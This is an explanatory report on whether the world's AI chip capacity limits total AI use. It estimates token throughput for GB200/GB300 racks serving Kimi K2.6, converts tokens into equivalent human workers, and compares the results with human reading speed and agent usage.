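# Computing capacity as a limit on total AI use

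## What could limit the total use of AI

Computing capacity is the amount of calculation that the world's AI chips can carry out in a given time. Every answer, image or action that an AI model produces uses some of it. The number of chips at any moment is finite, which limits how much all AI systems together can do. This limit may not matter in practice, because something else, such as the pace of the people who use AI, may keep total use well below it.

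### Chips, tokens and inference

An AI chip is a processor suited to the many simultaneous calculations that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, so a data centre can't use its chips without a large supply of electricity.

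AI chips vary widely in computing power, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's H100e value is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Two chips with the same rating on paper can still produce text at different speeds, partly because output also depends on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory.

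Text models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The OpenAI help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A paragraph is about 100 tokens. Before answering, some models also work through the problem in tokens that the user never sees, which OpenAI counts as output too.

Inference means running a finished model to produce output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) splits the process into two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for each one in memory. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chips have to fetch those stored results again, along with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Each parameter used requires one multiplication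 and one addition per token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the parameters), has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. That makes about 64 billion operations per token, or about 64 trillion for a 750-word answer (about 1,000 tokens). The actual total is higher because the model must also relate each token to the ones before it, which takes more computation as the context length, the number of tokens the model has to take into account, grows.

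Training is the earlier process that sets the parameters. It can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, but it ends, whereas inference runs again for every request. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the computing, according to Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who used to lead work on computing at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He was speaking in a 2026 Scientific American interview, *What is the AI compute crunch*. With older internet services such as Google's office software, a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one, but a person who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

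Demand for inference also peaks when people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. Providers can't save idle chip time from the night for the next afternoon, so the best they can do is persuade customers to move work that can wait to off-peak hours.

### From one person's pace to the world's total

Much AI use is still limited by how fast a person works. Someone types a request, reads the answer and decides what to ask next, and the system does nothing for them while they read. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one, depend less on human speed, but they are still slowed when they have to wait for a supervisor. The investor Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures of September 2026, reports that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months still needed human intervention.

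One person's pace limits that person's share of the work but not the total, so the changes AI brings need not be gradual. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If several million programmers, analysts and clerks each got through twice as much work as before, the combined output of their professions would double, possibly within a year or two, even though none of them would have seen anything superhuman at their own desk.

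The usual argument for a limit on total AI use is that data centres have finite computing capacity. Heim makes a version of this argument in Scientific American, saying that if there were 100 times more AI users tomorrow, there would not be enough computing to serve them. The argument rests on four premises.

1. All AI use consumes computing. The arithmetic above makes this close to certain, although a model small enough for a laptop runs on processors outside the usual counts of AI chips.
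2. The stock of computing is finite at any moment. A software company can often grow tenfold at short notice, but more computing means more factories, memory and power, none of which anyone can conjure up in a week.
3. People want more AI use than the stock can serve. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, but its ranges for the present levels overlap so widely that either could be the larger.
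4. Few hands control the stock. Five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held around 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by an estimate from Epoch AI.

Total AI use has a limit because each use consumes computing capacity and the stock of chips is finite, but actual use may not reach that limit. If people wanted only a tenth of what the chips could produce, total use would depend on how fast people could use AI or how much they wanted to, and the extra chips would sit idle.

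The claim about demand is also the least precise of the four, because how much AI people want to use depends on its price. If the price of a token rises far enough, the chips can meet the remaining demand, but the less valuable uses and the poorer users are left out. Heim expects prices to do this eventually, but he thinks AI companies currently prefer to limit each customer's use so that everyone gets some service. A shortage can therefore lead to refusals or higher prices, and an observer who looks only for refusals will miss shortages that raise prices instead.

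Concentrated ownership of the chips affects whether their owners could deliberately limit AI use, but not how much the chips can produce.

Someone could accept all four premises and still expect fast change, because a limit on the level of AI use at a given date differs from a limit on its growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If AI use had been at the limit throughout that year, with the same share of chips serving users, it would have tripled too, and more than tripled if each unit of computing also yielded more output. The reply shows that change must be slow only if the limit is low, the limit rises slowly, or somebody keeps use below it.

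### Ceilings, rate limits and throttles

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, began posting screenshots showing that they had reached their five-hour usage limit after 20 minutes. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. This episode does not show that the world had run out of AI chips.

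A ceiling is the physical upper limit on total AI use at a given time, not a limit that anyone chooses. It comes from inference capacity, which is the most output per second that existing chips can produce from a given model at a given request length.

A rate limit is a provider's cap on how much one user or customer may use in a set period, like those OpenAI imposed during a surge of image requests in March 2025. It doesn't cap total use, because twice as many customers under the same limit can use twice as much. Rate limits are also not proof of a chip shortage. A provider has reason to restrain its heaviest users even when it has chips to spare, because on a flat subscription of $20 a month they can use more computing than their fee covers.

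When a computing shortage does cause a rate limit, it may affect only one company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide, which puts Anthropic's share at a tenth or less. Anthropic could have been turning customers away while other companies had spare capacity.

A throttle is a deliberate cap on AI use across all users, whoever imposes it. Under a throttle, chips that could serve people would sit idle or do other work. A single provider can't impose a throttle by serving less, because its customers can go to a competitor. Anyone who wants to throttle AI use must control most of the capacity or most of the companies that sell it. A ceiling set by scarce capacity requires no such coordination, so evidence of scarcity is of little use in judging whether anyone could ration capacity to slow AI down.

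### The resource constraint

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a formal version of the capacity argument, using a model of an economy in which AI systems can do every kind of economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, lists his draft, dated 22 October 2025, as chapter 9 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* and marks it as preliminary.

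Let ω stand for a kind of work, such as translation or bookkeeping, and let Q_t(ω) be the computing that the economy spends on it at time t. Let Q_t be the total number of computations that all data centres and chips can perform per unit of time. Then, adding up over every kind of work,

Σ Q_t(ω) ≤ Q_t

A second quantity, α_t(ω), is the amount of computing needed for one unit of the work. A unit is what a person would produce in a unit of time. An amount of computing Q_t(ω) therefore produces Q_t(ω) ÷ α_t(ω) units of work, in addition to what people produce. If bookkeeping needs 2 units of computing per unit of work and the economy has 100, AI systems can do at most 50 units of bookkeeping, leaving no computing for translation. If no computer system can yet do a job, α is infinite.

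The inequality is an accounting constraint, so it holds whether or not the rest of the model is right. The chapter's larger results need much stronger assumptions. Restrepo derives that long-run output grows at the same rate as computing, but he assumes that α becomes finite for all work and that Q_t grows without bound. He also assumes that AI systems need no human guidance, so his model leaves out the supervisor's pace. The growth result therefore does not carry over to an economy in which people still direct most AI systems, though the inequality still applies there.

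One of his points applies well before that stage. Even where AI can do a job, it may be better to leave the job to people and use the scarce computing elsewhere. A shortage of chips would then affect which work AI does as well as how much.

Restrepo puts the present size of Q_t at 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate that is now too low. Epoch AI counts about 27,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips sold by the end of 2025. Each rack has a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so this product line alone provides about 2 × 10²². The comparison is rough because the GB200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which runs faster than arithmetic on longer numbers, but that alone does not explain a twentyfold gap.

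### Four factors

For the purpose of putting numbers in, the constraint can take a more practical form:

total AI work = chips × share used for inference × output per chip ÷ computing per task

If chips are measured in H100e, output in tokens per second and computing per task in tokens, the result is a number of tasks per second. The first three terms together give the computing available to users, and the last has the same role as Restrepo's α.

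"Chips" means chips in operation, which are fewer than chips sold because installation takes time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming a delay of one to two quarters after sale.

The share of computing used for inference is what remains after research and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for inference in 2025 and less than half in 2024. Heim mentions reports that about 60% goes to research and development. Setting the inference share to 1 gives the upper limit on total AI use. Companies choose to use a smaller share, and they can change that choice much faster than they can build a data centre.

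Output per chip is the number of tokens a chip delivers per second. It depends on model size, context length and software as well as hardware, and it can change a lot in a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that capacity for agents' workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Computing per task is the number of tokens that a piece of work takes from start to finish, including hidden reasoning and failed attempts. An average request contains about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, according to usage data cited by Epoch AI. A coding agent's requests average around 25,000 tokens of input, and the agent may make many of them before it finishes the job.

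Others have used variants of this formula. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides the tokens that AI systems process in a day by the tokens that a human worker processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Milkweed combines the last two factors and estimates that an H100 can do one hour of expert human work in half an hour, for tasks that models can already do. If every chip ran inference, his figure of 4 million H100e for the end of 2024 means that AI could do at most 8 million hours of human work per hour, compared with a workforce of about a billion knowledge workers.

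His figure for the stock of chips is out of date. Updating it to 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents, with half of them on inference, gives 12 to 16 million hours of work per hour, still under 2% of what those billion workers would do. This result depends on the assumption that a chip takes half an hour to do an hour of work. If it took three minutes, the same chips would do ten times as much work.

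## How many tokens the world's AI chips can produce

Output per chip is the hardest of the four factors to estimate because it depends on many things. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (25 May 2026), Epoch AI therefore chose one model, one generation of chips and three request lengths, and calculated how long the chips would need for each length. The result is a calculated maximum, not a count of tokens actually produced.

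### The chips, the model and the requests

Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that all of them sit in racks of 72 linked chips, which makes 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks.

The calculation depends mostly on how fast each rack does arithmetic and how fast it moves data out of memory. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes per second out of memory. A GB300 rack has the same memory bandwidth but does arithmetic one and a half times as fast.

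The model is Kimi K2.6, which in May was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, slightly more than the averages in real usage data. Two longer cases, with 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, represent coding agents. Epoch AI also requires that each user receive at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed at which Kimi's developer, Moonshot, serves the model.

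### Prefill and decode

For each stage of a request, Epoch AI compares the time the rack needs for arithmetic with the time it needs for moving data. The rack can do both at once, so each stage takes as long as the longer of the two.

During prefill, the chips store a key and a value for each input token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to determine whether the earlier token is relevant and, if so, takes information from the value. Engineers call this process attention and the stored keys and values the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token it wrote.

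Prefill processes the input tokens in parallel, so the rack can read the parameters from memory once for thousands of tokens. Prefill therefore requires a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. Multiplying 8,000 tokens by the 32 billion parameters each uses takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.7 milliseconds on a GB200 rack, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Reading the parameters takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does it only once for all users.

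During decode, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model, and the chips read the parameters again on every pass. A single token needs only a small part of Kimi K2.6, but different tokens need different parts, so with hundreds of users the chips read nearly all 500 gigabytes on each pass. Doing this 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds.

On each pass the chips must also read every user's KV cache, which takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens of input. The context grows from 8,000 to almost 9,000 tokens as the model writes, averaging about 8,500. (Epoch AI's written formula would give 4,500, but the calculation uses the correct average.) Reading the cache a thousand times adds about half a millisecond per user.

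For B users on one GB200 rack, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5B | 868 + 0.5B |
| Both | 1.5B | 869 + 0.5B |

Epoch AI first puts the arithmetic in decode at 0.3B but later adds it in as 0.5B. The results below also use 0.5B.

### Why serving many users together raises output

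With few users, a rack spends almost all of its decode time reading parameters. Reading them takes as long for one user as for several hundred, so providers group requests into batches that share each read.

They can also overlap the two stages. Decode leaves the arithmetic units partly idle, and prefill leaves the memory connection partly idle, so a rack can work on the next batch's input while it writes the current batch's answers. Engineers call this chunked prefill. If the overlap were perfect, the time for one full cycle would be the larger of the two totals in the table:

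cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

With 100 users, a cycle takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 500 users, it produces about 447,000. At roughly 870 users, the two totals are equal and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users doesn't raise it further. With 2,000 users, a cycle takes 3 seconds, and each user's share drops to about 330 tokens per second, from about 770 at 870 users.

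The turning point is a general feature of inference. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an earlier Epoch AI paper, derives it for the simplest case, a model that uses all its parameters for every token and handles only short requests:

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × W)

Here b* is the critical number of users, p the bytes per parameter, C the operations the chip can perform per second, and W the bytes it can read from memory per second. A provider can add users without slowing anyone down until it reaches b*. Beyond that, extra users make everyone wait longer and don't lower the cost of a token. The formula doesn't include the size of the model because reading and arithmetic both grow in proportion to it.

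A GB200 rack with half-byte parameters would have a b* of about 310. Kimi K2.6 differs from the simple case in two ways. It reads about 30 parameters for every one that a given token uses, which favours larger batches, but its long inputs add arithmetic, which favours smaller ones.

### Guessing ahead

Even in a large batch, an ordinary decode pass yields only one token per user. Speculative decoding can yield more. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read input, keeping those that agree with its own predictions. Each accepted token saves a pass, and the draft model is small enough that it adds almost no computation. Many newer models have a built-in component that drafts the tokens.

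Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding makes decode about three times as fast at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the rack's total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The gain depends on spare arithmetic capacity, because checking several guesses saves no time once arithmetic is the bottleneck. Speculative decoding therefore lets a rack get close to its maximum output with fewer users, but does little to raise that maximum.

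With all this included, Epoch AI gives two figures for the theoretical output of a GB200 rack, 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second. The lower figure fits better with its total of 36 billion tokens per second for all the racks, if a GB300 rack produces 1.5 times as much as a GB200 rack.

### From theory to real racks

No rack reaches its specified performance. To correct for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark runs open-weight models on real chips with different numbers of simultaneous users, and every result links to a public log of the run.

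Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, and compared the waiting times in each run with those its formulas predicted. On average the formulas overestimated performance fivefold. It then fitted three corrections:

- Chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed.
- They achieve 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. This includes time lost to communication between chips, which the formulas leave out.
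- Every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

The fixed delay makes the most difference to the user. At 5 milliseconds per token, each user can receive at most 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding, rather than the 770 in the idealised example. The delay also raises the best batch size above 870, because a larger batch spreads the delay over more tokens.

A delay of this size is plausible. Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results several times in each layer. Erdil's rough formula for the time this takes gives about 4.8 milliseconds per token for an 80-layer model spread over 72 chips. The formula uses delays typical of older hardware, so the close match is partly luck.

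The corrections lower a GB200 rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second. Almost all of the drop comes from the 65% arithmetic efficiency, because the rack has reached its arithmetic limit.

### Three totals

The middle column below shows the corrected model's totals for all 48,000 racks. The right-hand column adds the input tokens the racks would have to read to produce that output.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
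|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Shared equally among everyone on Earth, these totals would come to between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens per person per month.

Output falls fortyfold from the shortest requests to the longest, although the input is only 16 times as long. Most of the fall comes from processing the extra input. For the same 1,000 tokens of output, a request in the first row involves 9,000 tokens in total and one in the last row involves 129,000, about 14 times as many. If every token took the same amount of chip time, output would fall 14-fold.

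The remaining factor of almost three comes from attention. An input 16 times as long has 16 times as many tokens, and each is compared with 16 times as many earlier tokens on average, so the arithmetic for attention grows about 256-fold while the rest of prefill grows 16-fold. Attention is a small part of the arithmetic at 8,000 tokens but the largest part at 128,000. Batching also helps less. At 25,000 tokens of input, the theoretical turning point falls from 870 users per rack to 130, because each user's input already requires so much arithmetic.

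An estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce therefore means little unless it specifies the length of the requests. The same racks could meet demand for short chats many times over and still be too few for agents that work with very long contexts.

### Benchmark results since May

Newer measurements suggest that Epoch AI's figure for short requests is too high for racks as they run today. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, whose latest result is from 7 August 2026, reports 4,594 tokens per second per chip for GB200 racks and 5,601 for GB300 racks. As in Epoch AI's figure, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each user receives 50 tokens per second. The reported speeds appear to include input tokens, since SemiAnalysis converts them into a price per million total tokens. If so, only one token in nine is output, and a GB200 rack produces about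 37,000 output tokens per second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's 400,000.

The best results for this family of models are higher. SemiAnalysis pools Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code in one comparison and reports 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 chip at 64 tokens per second per user, or about 72,000 output tokens per rack. For GB300 chips, its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* gives 10,203 at nearly the same speed per user.

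If every rack matched these best results, the total for short requests would be about 3.7 billion output tokens per second instead of 20 billion. At the rates measured for K2.6 alone, it would be about 1.9 billion.

Part of the gap may come from speed, because Epoch AI accepts service as slow as 35 tokens per second, and a rack that serves each user more slowly can take on larger batches. Another part may come from extrapolation, because the highest-output runs available to Epoch AI used much less than a full rack. SemiAnalysis also tests publicly available software, and the large AI companies may have better software of their own. The 20 billion figure could still be right as a physical ceiling, but the evidence better supports 2 to 4 billion as what these racks would deliver with public software.

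The same measurements show that output depends heavily on the speed a provider promises. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed per user on GB200 racks from 64 to 141 tokens per second, output per chip fell 92%, from 8,980 to 733. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares the choice to that between a bus, which carries many people cheaply but slowly, and a race car, which carries one or two people quickly at a high cost per person. Some providers already sell a fast mode at a higher price, and each customer who buys it uses chip time that could have served several others at normal speed.

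### Agents and repeated input

For agents, Epoch AI's model may instead underestimate how many tokens a rack can produce. It assumes that the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch for every request. But an agent sends many requests in a row, and each one repeats almost all of the previous one and adds a few lines at the end.

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a test built from 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis reports in its articles that a provider could theoretically take a median of 99.2% of the input from an existing KV cache. At that rate, the provider would need to process only about 1,100 of the 142,000 input tokens.

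Without the prefill, long requests take much less chip time, and most of that time goes to reading the cache. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. At 128,000 tokens the cache holds about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it for every token they write. A rack that achieves 30% of its rated bandwidth can do this about 38,000 times per second, so all the racks together could produce about 1.8 billion output tokens per second, compared with Epoch AI's 500 million. This estimate leaves out the time for reading parameters and the fixed delay, which would lower the result, and speculative decoding, which would raise it. The 30% was also fitted to short requests and may not hold for long ones.

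Providers can't always reuse a cache, though. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for fewer than 3,000 caches of this size alongside the model. While an agent waits for a program to finish, its cache either takes up space that another user needs or has to move to slower memory. If the next request goes to a machine that doesn't have the cache, the chips have to process the whole input again.

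It's also unclear how long agents' requests usually are. SemiAnalysis selected sessions with at least 20 requests, which favours long ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, another benchmark based on real coding sessions, includes contexts that grow beyond 100,000 tokens, but Nvidia says the benchmark's requests average about 27,000. That is close to Epoch AI's middle case, which gives a total of 6 billion.

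The penalty for long contexts also depends on how a model handles attention. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which saves memory traffic but requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode. In most attention layers of its successor, Kimi K3, a fixed-size summary replaces the growing list of keys and values, so the work those layers do for each new token does not increase with the length of the text. The remaining layers still use full attention. For a model of this kind, output would fall much less than fortyfold.

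### Larger models and other chips

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size or design of their models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for them, but prices give a hint. Epoch AI notes that output from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much as output from Kimi K2.6. It guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot charges little more than its costs. On that guess, a token from GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much computing, and the total for short requests would be about 5 billion instead of 20 billion. The total would be higher for smaller models. Kimi K2.6 was only about as capable as OpenAI's best model of August 2025, so an estimate based on it better reflects the supply of good AI than the supply of the best AI.

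The estimate also leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Those chips probably don't perform as well for their rated power as the ones it counts. In SemiAnalysis' ranking, a GB200 in a 72-chip rack produces a third more than a B200, a chip of the same generation in a smaller server. If the omitted chips did perform as well, the totals would be two and a half times as high, or 50 billion output tokens per second for short requests.

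On the other hand, Epoch AI assumes every rack sold is installed and runs inference full time, which overstates the capacity available to users at the end of 2025. The stock of chips has also grown since then, so all these totals are out of date.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that all providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or 5 billion per second. If that figure includes input, and eight out of nine tokens are input, output is about 600 million tokens per second. This is well below even the 2 to 4 billion that the benchmark results imply for short requests, but it doesn't prove that chips are idle, because longer requests, larger models, faster service and training could each account for much of the gap.

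## How much work those tokens amount to, and where human pace still sets the limit

How much work AI could do at a given number of tokens per second depends on how many tokens go into a day of human work, and estimates of the latter differ more than a hundredfold.

### Digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run, starting with the number of tokens OpenAI's models processed in a day.

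OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day at a utilisation of 5% to 30%. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Traffic figures suggest a total in the lower part of that range. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion.

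Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This figure depends on a GPT-5 token being worth as much as a token of human thought, which it often isn't. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need, while other tasks take it many more.

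Epoch AI therefore also used tasks from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then tests AI models on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens correspond to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

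Epoch AI combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the models can already do. Most jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computing, so 7 million digital workers could not have taken over 7 million jobs.

An older method compares chips with brains. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would equal only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 70 times. Part of that gap arises because these brains would work around the clock, matching about 350,000 people who work eight-hour days. The rest is hard to interpret because nobody knows the brain's computing power precisely.

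Milkweed's rate of two hours of human work per H100-hour gives a result closer to Epoch AI's. A chip running nonstop would do 48 hours of work a day, or six eight-hour workdays, so OpenAI's 480,000 H100e would do the work of about 2.9 million workers. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because Milkweed also relied on METR's tasks.

Because chips run around the clock and people don't, counting in working days also raises the earlier worldwide figure from under 2% of a billion knowledge workers to between 4% and 5%, or 36 to 48 million people.

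*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, puts the world total much lower. It estimates about 6.8 million from the number of chips, 8 million from AI companies' revenue and 15.4 million from the electricity available. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's 7 million, but Epoch AI counted one company, whose inference chips made up only a few percent of the world's stock.

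Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many tokens a working day takes. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Milkweed cites, agents used an average of 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. An estimate can therefore change almost sixtyfold depending on whether it includes input, most of which may be repeated text that takes little computing to process. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally assumed 140 million tokens per working day. Its author cut this to about 10 million after seeing data on real agent sessions. That change alone means a given supply of tokens can support 14 times as many workers.

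More recent estimates count agents instead of workers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper models.

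If each of those agents did an hour of human work per hour, they would match roughly 100 to 510 million people on eight-hour days. That assumption is very doubtful, because an agent can finish an hour's work in minutes or spend an hour on a failed attempt. Data centres may also not be ready when the chips arrive. Millions of agents can't necessarily work on the same project, either. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even fully automated research could be held back by the difficulty of dividing a project among so many workers and combining the results.

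### What people can read

When a person reads the text, their reading speed is also a limit. Andrew Ng, in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, assumes that a person reads about 250 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 5.6 tokens per second. A service that delivers 35 tokens per second produces text about six times as fast as its customer reads, so the chips can spend most of their time on other customers.

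A reader takes in 10,000 tokens in half an hour. If 1.2 billion people, somewhat more than OpenAI alone serves, each read AI output for half an hour a day, they would need an average of 140 million output tokens per second. That is less than 1% of the ceiling of 20 billion per second that Epoch AI calculates for short requests. If all 8.2 billion people on Earth read for an hour a day, they would need 1.9 billion tokens per second, about a tenth of that ceiling.

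At 20 billion tokens per second, the chips would produce enough text in a day to keep about 11 billion people reading for eight hours.

The margin is smaller if benchmark results are the better guide to what the chips deliver, since they suggest the chips can produce only 2 to 4 billion tokens per second for short requests. That would still easily cover half an hour of use a day for 1.2 billion users. An hour a day for everyone would use nearly all of the lower figure, though these racks hold only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

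Traffic estimates suggest that half an hour of reading a day is a reasonable order of magnitude, but that people may not read everything. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those are output, many of them in summaries above search results. The 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages, at 4,000 tokens each, add another 185 million per second. Spread over a billion users, the ChatGPT tokens would come to 16,000 a day each, or 48 minutes of reading. People probably read less than that, because many of the tokens are input or hidden reasoning, because they skim, or because the assumed message length is too high.

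Hidden reasoning makes computing demand less dependent on reading speed. If a model wrote ten hidden tokens for every visible one, the demand from 1.2 billion half-hour readers would rise from 140 million to 1.5 billion tokens per second. Demand also varies over the day, and a peak at three times the average would reach 4.6 billion tokens per second. This is well below the theoretical ceiling but above what the benchmark results support, so chat with a lot of reasoning could run short of capacity in the busiest hours.

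Reading speed doesn't limit input either. A user can upload a long report in a few seconds and read a short answer about it in half a minute. If every request had 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI's ceiling would be 500 million output tokens per second. Ordinary half-hour readers would use more than a quarter of that, even without hidden reasoning.

Human pace may not keep image and video generation within computing capacity. In March 2025, OpenAI imposed limits because of demand from people asking for pictures one at a time. A person reads about four words a second, while a second of video usually contains 24 or more frames. If producing half an hour of video took about 140 times as much computing as producing half an hour of text, 1.2 billion people each watching half an hour a day would reach the short-request ceiling.

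### Output that nobody reads

Agents do most of their work without a person reading along. Ng points out that an agent may repeatedly criticise and revise its own output, use other programs or work with other agents. It can easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows a person anything.

Epoch AI gives two indications of token use per person. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

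| Person | Output tokens per day | Time needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour reader | 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| Average Meta employee | 1 million | 50 hours |
| Apple engineer, full allowance on Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 250 hours |
| Apple engineer, full allowance on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 1,250 hours |

The Apple figures are allowances, so actual use may be much lower. The Meta figure depends heavily on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median request had about 320 input tokens for each output token. If Meta's requests were like that, the same 60 trillion tokens would contain only about 70,000 output tokens per employee per day. But each output token would come with far more input, so the chips' work would not fall in proportion.

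A person running several agents in parallel can get more than 24 hours of agent work done in a day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users at the company, where employees have easy access to agents, regularly got more than 60 hours done in a day. Median use among the company's researchers was 56 times as high as in November 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens generated inside the company. OpenAI sells Codex, and its staff are hardly typical users.

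Epoch AI estimated that about 14 million software developers worldwide use AI daily, based on a total of 30 million developers and a 2025 survey in which 47% said they did. If they all used AI as heavily as Meta's employees or up to Apple's allowance, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is twice what everyone on Earth would need to read AI output for an hour a day.

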